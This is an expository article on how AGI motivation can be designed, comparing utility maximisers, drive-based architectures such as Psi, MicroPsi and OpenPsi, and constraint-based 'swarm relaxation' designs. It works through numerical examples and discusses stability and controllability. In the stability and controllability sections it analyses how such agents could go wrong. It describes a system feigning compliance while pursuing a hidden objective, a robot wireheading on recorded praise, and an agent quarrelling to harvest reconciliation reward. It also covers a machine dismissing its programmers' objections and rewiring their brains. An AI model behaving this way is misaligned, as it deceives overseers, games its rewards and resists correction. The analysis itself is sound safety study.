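# Drive-based and constraint-based motivation in designs for artificial general intelligence

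## Goals, drives and constraints as ways to motivate a machine

A motivational system is the part of an agent that determines what the agent pursues and how strongly. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a robot or a computer program. Perception and memory give it a picture of the world, and planning gives it ways to change that world, but none of these determines which change to make. A chess program barely needs a motivational system because its designers gave it a single goal, winning. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can handle about as wide a range of problems as a person can, would face many things worth doing at once, and nobody would have written instructions for most of them.

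Researchers often treat motivation as one component of a cognitive architecture. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), which compares two long-running architectures, defines a cognitive architecture as the task-independent memory systems, data representations, processes and interfaces of an intelligent agent. For example, an agent would use the same memories and decision cycle for cooking and for chess, but the knowledge stored in those memories would differ. *Thoughts on Architecture* (2023) defines an architecture more theoretically, as a hypothesis about the fixed structures and processes that together yield a mind. An agent can have abilities that its architecture lacks. Soar, for instance, has no perceptual system for physical sensors, but Rosie, an agent built on Soar, does.

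*A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) surveys 84 architectures and sorts the ways they choose what to do next. Some check whether an action fits the present situation. Some estimate how much it would contribute to the current goal. Others add internal factors such as emotions and drives, which bias the choice without determining it. The social robot Kismet, for example, had three drives: to engage people, to engage toys and to rest. Most current chatbots have no explicit component of this kind. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) points out that any motivation they have is implicit in prompts or in fine-tuning (further training that shapes a model's behaviour).

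### One robot, three designs

The best-known account of how to choose comes from decision theory. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the action leads to it:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

Here P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o given action A, and U(o) is a number for how good that outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, she stays dry but encumbered whatever the weather, which has a utility of 5. Without it, she gets wet if it rains (0) and walks dry and free if it doesn't (10). Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. A utility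 maximiser is an agent that scores possible outcomes with one function and always picks the action with the highest expected score. Utility can stand for anything the agent values, such as pleasure, money or clean floors, and decision theorists today usually treat it as a measure of preference.

A household robot might have three concerns, each scored from 0 to 1: its battery, its knowledge of its surroundings and its owner's approval. This morning its battery is at 0.4, its knowledge of its surroundings is at 0.7 because someone has moved the furniture, and its owner's approval is at 0.5. The owner has asked the robot to clear the breakfast table, and the charging dock is free.

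To make the robot a utility maximiser, its designers might combine its three concerns into a single number, U = 2 × battery + 1 × map + 3 × approval, and have it choose the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose the map term stays at 0.7 whatever the robot does. Clearing the table succeeds with probability 0.8, which leaves the battery at 0.2 and raises approval to 0.9, for a score of 3.8. Otherwise the battery dies halfway through and approval falls to 0.2, for a score of 1.3. Clearing the table therefore has an expected utility of 3.3. Charging first is certain to fill the battery, but the owner has to wait and approval slips to 0.4, for a score of 3.9. Since charging scores higher, the robot goes to the dock.

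Drive-based designs start from homeostasis, a concept in physiology. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, defines it as the self-regulation by which a living thing keeps its internal conditions fairly steady while adapting to changes outside. The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word, building on the work of Claude Bernard in nineteenth-century France. He chose the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" because body temperature or blood sugar may vary within a range. The basic mechanism is negative feedback, in which a departure from the range triggers a response that reverses it. Ktesibios of Alexandria used negative feedback in a water clock in the third century BC. A float opened a valve when the water in the reservoir fell and closed it when the water rose again, as in a modern flush toilet. A living body runs many such loops at once, and higher centres can shift the range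 that a loop maintains.

A need is a quantity that the agent must keep near a target. The household robot could have a need for charge with a target of 0.6, a need for an accurate map with a target of 0.8 and a need for approval with a target of 0.6. All three levels fall without attention, as the battery drains, people move chairs and the owner forgets the robot's past work. An urge tells the rest of the robot how far a need is below its target. If the urge is simply the shortfall multiplied by a weight, and the weights are again 2, 1 and 3, the urges this morning are 0.4 for charge, 0.1 for the map and 0.3 for approval. The robot goes to the dock, as the utility maximiser did. Once the charge reaches 0.6, that urge disappears. Approval has meanwhile slipped to 0.4 and its urge has grown to 0.6, so the robot leaves to clear the table. Later it inspects the moved furniture. When all three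 needs are at their targets, no urge remains, and nothing in the design rewards the robot for getting more praise.

Designers could also write a utility function that peaks at the same targets, so the contrast with the utility maximiser is less sharp than it looks. One of the main disputes about these systems is whether they actually differ from utility maximisers or are only described differently.

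The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner worked out a design of this kind in his Psi theory, and the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach developed it into an architecture, MicroPsi. According to Bach's *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* (2012), a MicroPsi agent receives a pleasure signal when a need moves towards its target and a displeasure signal when it moves away. The agent learns from these signals which situations satisfy its needs. Ben Goertzel and the group behind OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, adapted the model under the name OpenPsi and gave their system several simultaneous top-level goals, which it pursues for their own sake and from which it derives subgoals. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes the newer version of the project, traces the model from Dörner through Bach to a 2011 doctoral thesis by Cai Zhenhua, who explored it with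 simple agents in a simulated 3D world.

Mikeda and Goertzel continue this line of work with conversational agents, whose needs include competence, affiliation and the reduction of uncertainty. Their agent is meant to regulate these quantities towards "acceptable target bands" rather than maximise nurturing forever "like some pathological caretaker". Their architecture is only partly formalised mathematically, and they say it is not a complete implemented system.

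A third way to motivate the robot is to use many weak constraints instead of a master function or a short list of needs. A weak constraint is a preference between parts of a system that has little effect alone and that other preferences can override. The robot might contain thousands of units, some of which respond to a low battery, crumbs on the table, the owner's tone of voice, the time of day or the memory of a collision in the hall. Others correspond to fragments of possible actions. A unit for low charge slightly strengthens the units for docking, while a unit for an impatient voice slightly weakens them and slightly strengthens those for clearing the table. In a process called relaxation, all the units repeatedly adjust to one another until they satisfy the constraints between them as well as possible. The robot then takes the action the network has settled on.

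In *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation* (2020), the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly describes a small working model of goal choice by relaxation. A simulated rat named Emery forages in a maze with meat, water, sugar and vegetables in four different places. On each run Emery lacks two things, such as water and vitamins. Separate groups of simulated neurons represent the available outcomes, their possible drawbacks (the meat may be rotten) and the movements required, and these groups influence one another until they converge on one target. Emery has both bodily needs and constraints, so a designer can combine drive-based and constraint-based motivation.

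Richard Loosemore of Wells College proposed building an AGI's entire motivation this way. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he calls the result a Swarm Relaxation Intelligence and contrasts it with "Canonical Logical AI", his name for systems that reason with explicit propositions and act to maximise expected utility. In a swarm relaxation system, individual units may have no readable meaning, and any utilities the system computed would not play a pivotal role. Loosemore outlines a class of designs but presents no working program. His existing examples are human beings.

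### Three senses of stability

Loosemore argues that his alternative avoids the "unstable and unfriendly behavior" expected of logical utility maximisers. Mikeda and Goertzel also attach a stability condition to their architecture, but they mean a different property. Distinguishing three senses of "stability", namely behavioural stability, robustness to error and goal persistence, makes much of the disagreement over these designs easier to follow.

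An agent has behavioural stability if it neither flickers between motives nor lets one grow unchecked. Suppose the robot's urges for charge and for approval are almost equal. It sets off for the dock, but its owner sighs and the urge for approval becomes stronger. It turns towards the kitchen, uses a little more battery, and the urge for charge becomes stronger again. The robot could keep switching all morning without reaching either place. One remedy is to have it switch only when a new motive exceeds the current one by some margin. Belief-desire-intention architectures, an older family of agent designs, use a related solution. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) explains that in these architectures an intention persists until a set condition triggers reconsideration, which guards against drifting goals and endless replanning.

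Too much commitment causes the opposite problem. According to O'Reilly, people pursuing an active goal develop a kind of tunnel vision and sometimes neglect other important needs, and makers of video games exploit this with a steady supply of small rewards. A robot with too wide a margin would keep polishing the table until its battery died.

Mikeda and Goertzel's condition constrains how an agent updates its motivational state. Two slightly different starting states must be closer together after the update than before it, apart from a small allowance. This prevents a slight disturbance from growing over a few cycles into a large difference in behaviour. Meeting the condition does not show whether the goals were the right ones.

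Robustness to error means that a mistake in one part of the motivational specification changes behaviour only a little. A utility maximiser can lack this robustness, as the umbrella example shows. If the walker's three utilities change from 0, 5 and 10 to 2, 4 and 8, the order of preference stays the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the advice changes from taking it to leaving it. Designers who get the ranking right but the spacing wrong can therefore get the wrong action. The household robot is just as sensitive. If its designers give approval a weight of 5 instead of the correct 3, clearing the table scores 4.82 against 4.7 for charging, and the robot sets off to clear the table despite a one-in-five chance of its battery dying on the way.

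Loosemore favours constraints largely because distributing motivation over many of them would make a design depend much less on "explicit, single-point-of-failure encoding" of goals. As a rough illustration, if 62 of 100 equal constraints favour docking and 38 oppose it, reversing one by mistake leaves 61 in favour and 39 opposed. The argument is reasonable for scattered, independent mistakes but weaker for mistakes that many constraints share, as they would if the robot had learned all of them from an owner who praised only speed. The count also simplifies relaxation, in which each unit reacts to the others and a small change near a tipping point can send the network to a different result. No design makes up for something its builders left out. If the cat's safety isn't reflected in the function, the needs or the constraints, the robot has no reason to step around it.

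Goal persistence means that the agent's motives stay the same, or change only within limits, as it learns and rewrites itself. A robot can lose goal persistence even though its behaviour is orderly every day. For example, over some months, learning might attach the robot's need for approval to the sound of praise, and the robot might end up playing itself recordings of a satisfied owner.

A machine can have goal persistence but lack robustness to error, as a fanatic does. The nanny in Loosemore's title is an example, taken from scenarios that other writers had put forward as warnings. Programmed to maximise human pleasure, it concludes that everyone should be on a dopamine drip. It also has behavioural stability, since it does not dither. But its goal was specified wrongly from the start, so persistence only preserves the mistake. Loosemore considers the scenario incoherent, because a machine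 intelligent enough to be unstoppable would know that its own reasoning can fail. The robot stuck in the hallway has the reverse problem in a milder form, because its needs are sensible and persistent but it gets nothing done.

### Three parts of controllability

An agent is controllable to the extent that its designers can predict its behaviour, change that behaviour in the direction they intend, and correct or stop the agent. Designers may be able to do one of these without the others, just as an agent can be stable in one sense but not in another.

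A machine's behaviour is easiest to predict when its motivational state is visible. An engineer who reads urges of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 on the robot's display can predict that it will head for the dock. Mikeda and Goertzel make such inspection a central aim. They want to be able to trace why the system acted as it did to a motivational state and a choice among named actions. They also concede that a system might learn to simulate compliance while optimising some hidden objective, in which case the display would mislead. An engineer can learn much less from inspecting a network of thousands of constraints, many of which have no readable meaning.

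Designers can steer a machine only if their deliberate changes have the intended effect, and robustness to error makes this harder. If one wrong constraint in a hundred barely alters the robot's conduct, correcting a single constraint will have just as little effect, so the designers must find and change many together. A single wrong weight could send the utility maximiser to the wrong task, but its designers can also correct it by changing a single weight, provided they know which one.

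Correction happens after something has gone wrong, when the owner says "stop" or the programmers object. Loosemore observes that the nanny scenario makes sense only if the machine answers the programmers' objection with "I don't care". He proposes that part of the program check the machine's plans against what the programmers say they meant. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Loosemore quotes, had called such a check a good idea but warned that it could also fail, because a system told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do better by rewiring their brains. Loosemore replies that a machine obliged to ask before acting would have had to ask before doing that. Goal persistence also affects correction, since an agent that resists every influence on its goals will resist its designers' attempts to change them.

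The claim that drives or constraints are safer than a utility function combines several claims, and a design may do well on one and badly on another. A comparison should therefore say in what sense one design is better and on what evidence. Some of the evidence is argument, like Loosemore's case against the nanny. Some is mathematical and holds only under stated assumptions, and some comes from observing running programs, people and large language models.

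## Needs, urges and modulators in Psi theory and MicroPsi

Psi theory is an attempt to explain thinking, emotion and motivation as parts of one mechanism. Dietrich Dörner and fellow psychologists at the University of Bamberg developed it and wrote much of it as a computer program. In *Das Leben von Ψ* ("The Life of Ψ"), Dörner, Schaub and Detje describe the program's central character as a steam engine on wheels that lives on a simulated island. It burns oil from sunflowers and hazelnuts and draws water from puddles. Falling rocks can damage its shell. Nobody tells it where to go, and most of its behaviour follows from having to keep its tanks full. They chose a steam engine to show that the principles are general enough to make even something normally lifeless act like a living thing.

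A version called James also had to collect harmless lumps of nuclear fuel from dunes and rocks. Besides water, fuel and an intact shell, James needs information. In *Der agentenorientierte, sozionische Ansatz mit PSI*, Dörner, Levi and colleagues specify that it needs certainty, which rises when its predictions come true, and competence, which rises when its actions have an effect. They also add a need for affiliation, meaning signs of acceptance from others. *PSI* (2013), a later statement of the theory, lists five basic human needs.

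Joscha Bach began work on MicroPsi in 2003. In *Studying Emotion and Interaction between Autonomous Cognitive Agents*, Bach (2005) says the project aims to turn Psi theory into a cognitive architecture, with formal models of the theory's concepts and a toolkit for building and testing agents. A MicroPsi agent is a network in which activation spreads from node to node, and its knowledge, control structures and learning all use the same kind of network. In *A Motivational System for Cognitive AI*, Bach (2011) proposed that designers fix a finite set of drives and let the agent learn its goals by reinforcement. MicroPsi 2 followed in 2012, with lighter software and the game Minecraft as an optional test world. In *Modeling Motivation in MicroPsi 2*, Bach (2015) added more social needs and described step by step how an agent decides, though the agents running at the time had only some of the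 needs.

A 2019 version for conversational agents added equations for how signals rise and fade and for the effects of events the agent only expects. Its developers tried it on videos of human actors. They marked events such as a rejection or a success, and the model computed the motivational states that should follow. They did not consider this enough to establish that the model is psychologically accurate. The equations below come from the 2019 version unless the text gives another year.

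### The needs, and why survival is not one of them

MicroPsi sorts needs into physiological, social and cognitive groups. The 2019 version works with twelve of them:

| Group | Need | What refills it | What depletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiological | Food | Eating | Time |
| Physiological | Water | Drinking | Perspiring |
| Physiological | Health | Healing | Injury |
| Physiological | Rest | Recovery | Exertion |
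| Social | Affiliation | Acceptance | Rejection |
| Social | Legitimacy | Virtue | Transgression |
| Social | Status | Winning | Losing |
| Social | Nurturing | Compassion | Pity |
| Social | Affection | Connection | Abandonment |
| Cognitive | Competence | Success | Failure |
| Cognitive | Uncertainty reduction | Confirmed expectations | Disappointed expectations |
| Cognitive | Aesthetics | Enjoyment | Disgust |

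Legitimacy is a private counterpart of affiliation in which the agent approves of itself for keeping to norms it has internalised, so it can behave well when nobody is watching. Competence covers success at particular skills, the ability to have visible effects on the world, and the agent's overall record of satisfying its needs. Bach uses it to explain procrastination. An agent that expects to fail at a hard task can restore its competence by switching to one it will probably succeed at. Aesthetics covers both a preference for certain sights and sounds and a need to replace clumsy mental representations with more efficient ones, which is meant to explain the appeal of an elegant proof.

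The needs all compete at the same level, and each has a weight that sets its importance relative to the others. This differs from Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, in which people attend to safety once they have eaten and to esteem once they are safe.

The table deliberately omits survival. *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* treats survival as an abstract concept, and Bach (2016), in *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture*, writes that physiological drives make an agent seek it only implicitly. An agent can register the level of a need, and particular events can raise or lower that level. The agent can have a gauge for water and a sensor for damage, but no single reading corresponds to staying alive. If it drinks when its water is low and avoids the places where rocks have hit it, it will usually survive, and an observer may describe it as trying to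 survive.

That description fails when a danger affects none of the agent's needs. For example, an agent has no reason to leave a room filling with a gas it cannot detect. The description also fails when another need is stronger. Bach points out that people often give up food, rest, health or even their lives to support a friend or save a child. A design with a separate and dominant survival need would have trouble reproducing this.

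### From an empty stomach to a learned goal

Each need has a value v between 0 (empty) and 1 (full). Most needs run down by themselves, and the 2019 version proposes an S-shaped curve for this:

σ(x) = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−12(x − 1/2)))

Here x measures how far the decay has progressed. The need is still at 0.95 a quarter of the way along, then drops to 0.5 at the halfway point and 0.05 at three quarters. An agent that has just eaten can therefore ignore food for some time, but its sustenance falls fastest when it is half gone.

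The shortfall produces an urge, whose strength is

α = ω · (clip(1 − v))²

where ω is the need's weight and v is its value at the previous time step. Clipping sets any number below 0 to 0 and any number above 1 to 1, and the squaring comes after it. Suppose all weights are 1, sustenance stands at 0.4 and affiliation at 0.7. The urges are then 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.3² = 0.09. In the 2015 version an urge was simply the distance from the target, which would have given 0.6 and 0.3. Squaring makes small shortfalls matter less and concentrates the agent on whatever is most depleted: hunger is now four times as strong as the urge for company instead of twice as strong. The 2019 version also limits urge strength to the range from 0 to 1, but the formula respects this limit only if no weight exceeds 1. An empty need with a weight of 2 would have an urge of 2.

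An urge first affects what the agent remembers and notices. It activates the memories that learning has linked to it, so a hungry agent recalls and spots food more easily. Dörner and colleagues illustrate this with a thirsty Ψ that dimly recalls having drunk somewhere with tufts of grass in front, a tree and a bush on the right, or possibly a cave. Even this poor memory gives Ψ something to look for.

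Next the agent must choose a goal. In Bach's 2015 account, it satisfies the urge at once if the means are in view and using them would not disrupt its current activity. Otherwise it tries to suppress the urge. If the urge is strong enough to take over, the agent looks for a remembered sequence of steps from its present situation to one that satisfied the need before. If it finds none, it tries to construct a plan. If that also fails, it temporarily gives up on the urge, and its need for exploration grows, making it more likely to look around or experiment. An urge with a goal and a plan is a motive, and the strongest motive becomes the agent's intention.

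When the agent eats, the value of its need for sustenance rises in proportion to that need's gain, a parameter between 0 and 1, and the agent receives a pleasure signal. The pleasure depends on how far the value rose, on the gain, and on a sensitivity setting, so a meal brings little pleasure to an agent that is nearly full. An injury or a failure lowers the value of a need in proportion to that need's loss, another parameter between 0 and 1, and causes pain. A nearly empty need can also cause continuous pain, which in one suggested setting begins when the value falls to 0.1.

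Pleasure and pain, multiplied by the weight of the need, drive learning. They strengthen the link between the need and the present situation, so that a place with sunflowers becomes a goal for hunger and a place with falling rocks becomes something to avoid. They also strengthen the links between the preceding situations and actions in the agent's record. After several meals, the agent has a chain of situations and actions that ends in food, and the next time sustenance runs low, the urge activates that chain.

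The agent also reacts to events it only expects. An expected event has a reward r, a certainty c, a time ε until it happens, and a skill s, which is the agent's chance of obtaining the benefit or escaping the harm. With d as the discount rate, the anticipated changes in the need are

δ⁺ = c · s · max(0, r / (1 + d·ε))

δ⁻ = c · (1 − s) · min(0, r / (1 + d·ε))

A dinner with friends five time units away, with r = 0.5, c = 0.8, s = 0.9 and d = 0.1, yields an anticipated reward of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.24. An equally large and equally likely quarrel, with r = −0.5, yields only −0.03, because the agent is good at avoiding quarrels. If its skill were 0.2, the quarrel would yield −0.21. These signals arise only when the agent attends to the event. In principle, it could therefore partly satisfy a need by daydreaming, although expected events have a separate gain, usually smaller than the one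 for real events.

### A strong need against an urgent one

Urge strength takes no account of time. A weak need may have only a short window in which the agent can satisfy it, so the 2019 version gives each need an urgency as well:

β = ω · (clip((k − time left) / k))²

The constant k is a time horizon, and a need with more time left than k has no urgency. For example, if k is 10 and affiliation has 1 time unit left because the agent's friends are about to leave, its urgency is 0.9² = 0.81. If sustenance has 8 units left, its urgency is 0.2² = 0.04. The urge for sustenance is stronger, at 0.36 against 0.09 for affiliation, but affiliation is much more urgent.

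The 2019 version has no rule for turning these four numbers into a choice. The problem could not arise in this form in the 2015 version, which defined urgency as the distance from the target divided by the whole range of the need. With a range from 0 to 1, urge and urgency were equal, and food would have ranked first on both.

Bach's 2015 decision procedure can fill the gap, but the result depends on the step at which one starts. The procedure estimates the strength of a motive from the expected reward, the urgency and the probability of success, and divides the result by the expected cost. Suppose the agent multiplies reward, urgency and probability, expects a reward as large as the urge it would remove, and considers both goals equally likely to succeed and equally costly. Affiliation then scores 0.09 × 0.81 = 0.073 and sustenance 0.36 × 0.04 = 0.014, so the agent sees its friends first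 and eats later, which is sensible because the food will still be there. At an earlier step, however, the agent looks for a plan to satisfy a new urge only if that urge is stronger than the one already in control. If the agent is already searching for food, the affiliation urge of 0.09 cannot displace the sustenance urge of 0.36, and its friends leave while it eats.

Dörner's rule is simpler. The motive selector in *Das Leben von Ψ* multiplies the strength of each need by the expected chance of satisfying it and picks the largest product. If food and the competing need are equally likely to be satisfied, it picks food because that need is stronger. Time affects the choice only through how long each shortfall has already lasted. The signal grows with the logarithm of the accumulated shortfall, so a lasting shortfall keeps strengthening it, but more and more slowly.

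### Six modulators

Needs and urges determine what the agent pursues. Modulators change how it goes about it, for example how quickly it acts or how much detail it considers. MicroPsi has six of them, and each moves gradually towards a target that depends on the state of the needs. The targets of three are

valence = (P − Q) / L

arousal = (U + B) / L − 1

dominance = √(v_comp · s) + s − 1

P and Q are the agent's combined pleasure and pain, U and B its combined urges and urgencies, and L the largest weight of any need. In the formula for dominance, v_comp is the value of the competence need and s is the agent's skill at its current goal. The combined quantities are not plain sums, because each additional signal adds only a fraction of the gap remaining below L.

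If we ignore its other needs, the hungry agent whose friends are leaving has U = 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.09 = 0.42 and B = 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.04 = 0.82. Its arousal therefore moves towards 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1, with time pressure contributing about twice as much as the strength of the urges. (The weights enter this calculation twice, once in each urge or urgency and once in the sum. Weights of 1 make no difference, but a weight of 2 would count fourfold.) If the agent's competence is 0.64 and its skill is 0.25, its dominance moves towards 0.4 + 0.25 − 1 = −0.35, and it will tend to back away. With a skill of 0.81, its dominance would move towards 0.53, and it would tend to approach.

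The other three modulators control attention. Resolution level is the amount of detail the agent considers. It rises with the strength of the urge behind the current goal and falls with its urgency, so the agent would plan its meal carefully but hurry to its friends with a rougher idea of the route. According to Dörner and colleagues, at a low resolution James makes fewer comparisons, reacts faster and mistakes things for others that resemble them. Exteroception, which Bach earlier called the securing rate, is how often the agent checks its surroundings instead of attending to its own thoughts. It falls when the leading motive is strong and urgent, and rises when the agent is uncertain or low in competence. Focus is how firmly the agent holds to its current goal.

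In MicroPsi, an emotion is a recognisable configuration of modulator settings, often directed at an object. There is no separate module for emotions. Bach describes anger as a combination of a blocked important goal, high arousal, low resolution, a high selection threshold and a readiness to punish whoever blocked the goal.

### How focus is meant to stop oscillation

Focus works as a selection threshold, an amount the agent subtracts from every rival urge before comparing it with the urge it is currently acting on. Suppose the agent is walking towards food with sustenance at 0.40 and affiliation at 0.39, which give urges of 0.360 for food and 0.372 for company. Without a threshold, the agent turns round and heads for company. On the way, sustenance drops to 0.38, the urge for food rises to 0.384, and the agent turns round again.

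With a threshold of 0.1, the urge for company counts as 0.272, so the agent continues to the food and eats. If affiliation has not changed, the agent leaves once sustenance passes 0.48, when the urge for food falls below 0.272. A threshold of 0.3 would have kept it eating until sustenance reached 0.73. The threshold must be larger than the amount by which the competing urge can exceed the current one during the journey, or the agent will still turn back partway. MicroPsi adjusts the threshold continuously, raising it when the current goal is strong or urgent, but there is no proof that this adjustment is always enough.

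Low general competence reduces focus, so an agent that has failed several times becomes easier to distract, which may make it fail more often.

With a low threshold, James will take on water if it happens to pass some while looking for fuel. Dörner and colleagues write that a high threshold makes it more concentrated but also more stubborn and rigid. In *Das Leben von Ψ*, a Ψ under heavy pressure from thirst stops thinking much, tries things at random and hurts itself in a place with falling rocks that it had learned to avoid. The story shows how an agent can become too rigid, which is the opposite failure from flickering. The modulators explain why both failures are hard to avoid together, since a strong and urgent motive raises the agent's focus while reducing how often it looks around.

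### Personality as a set of parameters

Since every need has a weight, a gain, a loss and a rate of decay, designers can build agents that share the same needs but differ in temperament. For example, two agents with a competence of 0.8 might suffer the same failure of size 0.4. If the first has a loss parameter of 0.9, its competence falls to 0.44 and its urge to restore competence is 0.31. If the second has a loss parameter of 0.2, its competence falls to 0.72 and its urge is 0.08. Dörner and his colleagues similarly expect a Ψ agent to have a resigned, depressive character if its competence rises slowly and falls fast, and a bold one if it rises fast and falls slowly.

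*Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* extends this to the "Big Five", the five dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality. A neurotic agent has high loss and fast decay in competence and certainty, so it needs constant reassurance and reacts badly when it fails to get it. An open agent also has fast decay in these needs but a high gain, so it finds exploring rewarding. A conscientious agent loses a lot by failing and gains little by succeeding, which makes it careful. Extraverts have fast decay, high gain and low loss in affiliation. Agreeable agents need company just as often, but they lose a lot from social disapproval and gain little from winning an argument, so they avoid arguments.

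These are plausible accounts of what the settings would do, but the same paper restricts the model to simple multi-agent simulations and leaves the comparison with people for later. The five traits also overlap. Neuroticism and conscientiousness both rest on large losses in competence and certainty, so increasing those losses makes an agent both more anxious and more careful. The 2019 version keeps this overlap. A designer who raises the loss parameter to make an assistant more careful may therefore also make it nervous.

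### Emptying a need in order to refill it

The extravert's settings expose a weakness in the reward system. Pleasure follows a rise in a need and pain follows a fall, while the level at which the need settles earns nothing. Suppose pain mirrors pleasure, so that the agent receives the rise multiplied by the gain g and pays the fall multiplied by the loss ℓ, with equal sensitivities. Over any period, its total reward is

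R = g · (sum of all rises) − ℓ · (sum of all falls)

If the need ends where it started, its total rise equals its total fall, so R = (g − ℓ) × (sum of all rises). R is then zero if g equals ℓ. If g is larger, any fluctuation that returns the need to its starting level makes R positive, and larger or more frequent fluctuations increase it.

Suppose affiliation has g = 0.8 and ℓ = 0.3. An agent that keeps it steady at 0.9 receives no reward or penalty. Another agent quarrels with its friends until affiliation drops to 0.4, which gives a penalty of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. It then makes up with them until affiliation is back at 0.9, which gives a reward of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The net reward is 0.25, and ten such quarrels would bring 2.5. If g and ℓ were swapped, each quarrel and reconciliation would bring a net penalty of 0.25.

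Several features of MicroPsi limit this loop but do not prevent it. The continuous pain of a depleted need would not deter the quarrelsome agent if that pain begins when the need's level falls to 0.1, since the agent's level never drops below 0.4. Discounting makes the later pleasure count for less than the immediate pain, but at a discount rate of 0.1 the agent still gains from the quarrel if the reconciliation is less than about 17 time units away. Bach specifies that cognition can change goals and priorities but cannot directly alter the needs. The agent therefore cannot lower and raise the level directly, but it can still do so by quarrelling and reconciling.

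Focus makes this problem worse because, in the 2019 implementation, it also amplifies the pleasure and pain of whichever need the agent is currently pursuing. During the reconciliation the agent is pursuing affiliation, so its pleasure is amplified, but the pain of the quarrel is not if the agent was pursuing another need at the time. An amplification of 1.5 would then give the agent more pleasure than pain overall, even if the two were equal before amplification.

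In Bach's 2015 account, pleasure and displeasure mark changes in an urge, and he ties rapid changes to actions and events. If slow decay causes no displeasure, an agent may be able to wait for a need to run down and then get the full reward for refilling it. People do something similar when they skip lunch before a feast.

The best protection is that the agent learns from pleasure but acts on its urges. With affiliation at 0.9, the urge for company is 0.01, so almost nothing prompts the agent to act, and it should have learned to avoid quarrels. An agent that acts only to satisfy a need or prevent its frustration would not seek out the loop. This protection lasts only as long as urges keep that role. The 2019 version lets developers use pleasure and pain as the reward for reinforcement learning, and a learning algorithm built to maximize reward would be rewarded for finding the loop. Whether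 such an agent would still count as drive-based is part of the dispute over whether urges amount to a utility function.

Even when urges control behaviour, one need can give an agent a motive to deplete another. In Psi theory, satisfying a need also raises competence, and raises it more the larger the need was beforehand. Dörner and colleagues build on this in James, which may go "on adventures" when it is short of competence and feels certain about its surroundings. It deliberately seeks out uncertain and risky situations because reducing uncertainty strongly raises its competence. Its designers intended James to lower its certainty in order to restore it, since an agent that never did so would learn much less about its island. The same mechanism could reward an agent for letting its fuel run low before each visit to the sunflowers.

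Designers could remove the profit by penalising falls at the same rate as they reward rises, including falls caused by decay, and by leaving focus out of the reward. But MicroPsi uses strong rewards for success to model extraversion and openness, and weak penalties for failure to model extraversion, so this change would remove part of its account of personality. The choice of reward rule matters in other drive-based designs too. Cos, Canamero and colleagues (2013) gave a different drive-based agent a learning system and placed it in environments with different distributions of resources. The way the agent computed reward from its motivational state strongly influenced its cycles of behaviour and the stability of its simulated physiology.

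## OpenCog's multiple goals and OpenPsi

OpenCog's designers specify goals at the start, as statements the system can reason about, whereas MicroPsi's designers give an agent needs and let it learn its goals. OpenCog's approach goes back to its predecessor, Novamente. According to *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel and his colleagues built Novamente after Webmind, a late-1990s attempt to run large numbers of pattern-recognising agents across the internet. Novamente kept its knowledge in one network, the Atomspace, whose nodes and links represent objects, concepts, procedures and the relations between them. In 2008 the team released large parts of Novamente as open-source software called OpenCog.

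### Novamente's Friendliness goal

In 2001 Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite itself should have one supreme goal, which he called Friendliness. It would pursue other goals only as far as it believed they served that one. In *Novamente goal system*, Goertzel (2002) described a looser structure with no built-in hierarchy of goals. Each goal was a node in Novamente's network, including one called MaximizeFriendliness. Programmers could still make this node dominate by constantly pumping activation into it, so that the system kept working on that goal. They could also encourage the system to form links marking other goals as special cases of Friendliness. Over time, the system would build something close to Yudkowsky's hierarchy.

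The result would differ somewhat from Yudkowsky's scheme, in which a goal such as acquiring knowledge loses all its force once the AI concludes that it no longer serves Friendliness. In Novamente, that goal has its own node, which may receive activation from elsewhere, so how far Friendliness dominates depends on the settings. Goertzel also doubted that the Friendliness goal would survive repeated self-modification, since a node's meaning lies in its links to a huge number of other nodes.

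### In this context, this procedure achieves this goal

OpenCog is a software framework. Goertzel (2012), in *CogPrime*, set out the cognitive design that he meant it to run, and the developers of Hyperon still treat CogPrime as their default model. Its basic unit of goal-directed knowledge is the cognitive schematic:

Context ∧ Procedure → Goal

This means that if the system carries out a certain procedure in a certain context, it can expect to achieve a certain goal. Each schematic has a truth value made up of an estimated probability and a measure of the evidence behind it. In 2007 and 2008 the team used a version of OpenCog to control dogs in a virtual world, and Goertzel draws his examples from that work. If a dog has asked Bob for food ten times and received it eight times, it might give a probability of 0.8 to the schematic "near Bob, asking brings food". After 800 successes in 1,000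 attempts, the probability would be the same, but the dog would have much more evidence for it.

When the dog has a complete schematic, it only has to estimate the probability. It can search its memory, run simulations or reason by analogy. If Bob hands over toys when asked, he may hand over food too, and if Jim is a lot like Bob, Jim may do the same.

When part of a schematic is missing, the dog has to fill it in. If a ball is in view and its owner says "fetch", it looks for a procedure that will please the owner. If it wants food and knows that begging has worked before, it looks for a context in which begging should work again, probably one with a friendly person in it. It can also create a subgoal, as when it sees other dogs heading for their food and may start following them. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), OpenCog's system for reasoning under uncertainty, does much of this reasoning.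 When PLN gets stuck, it can invoke MOSES, a program that searches for new procedures by a form of simulated evolution.

The system cannot reason about everything it has stored, so it also gives each node and link short-term and long-term importance values, which guide its attention. A schematic with a high probability may therefore have no effect on behaviour because the system never attends to it.

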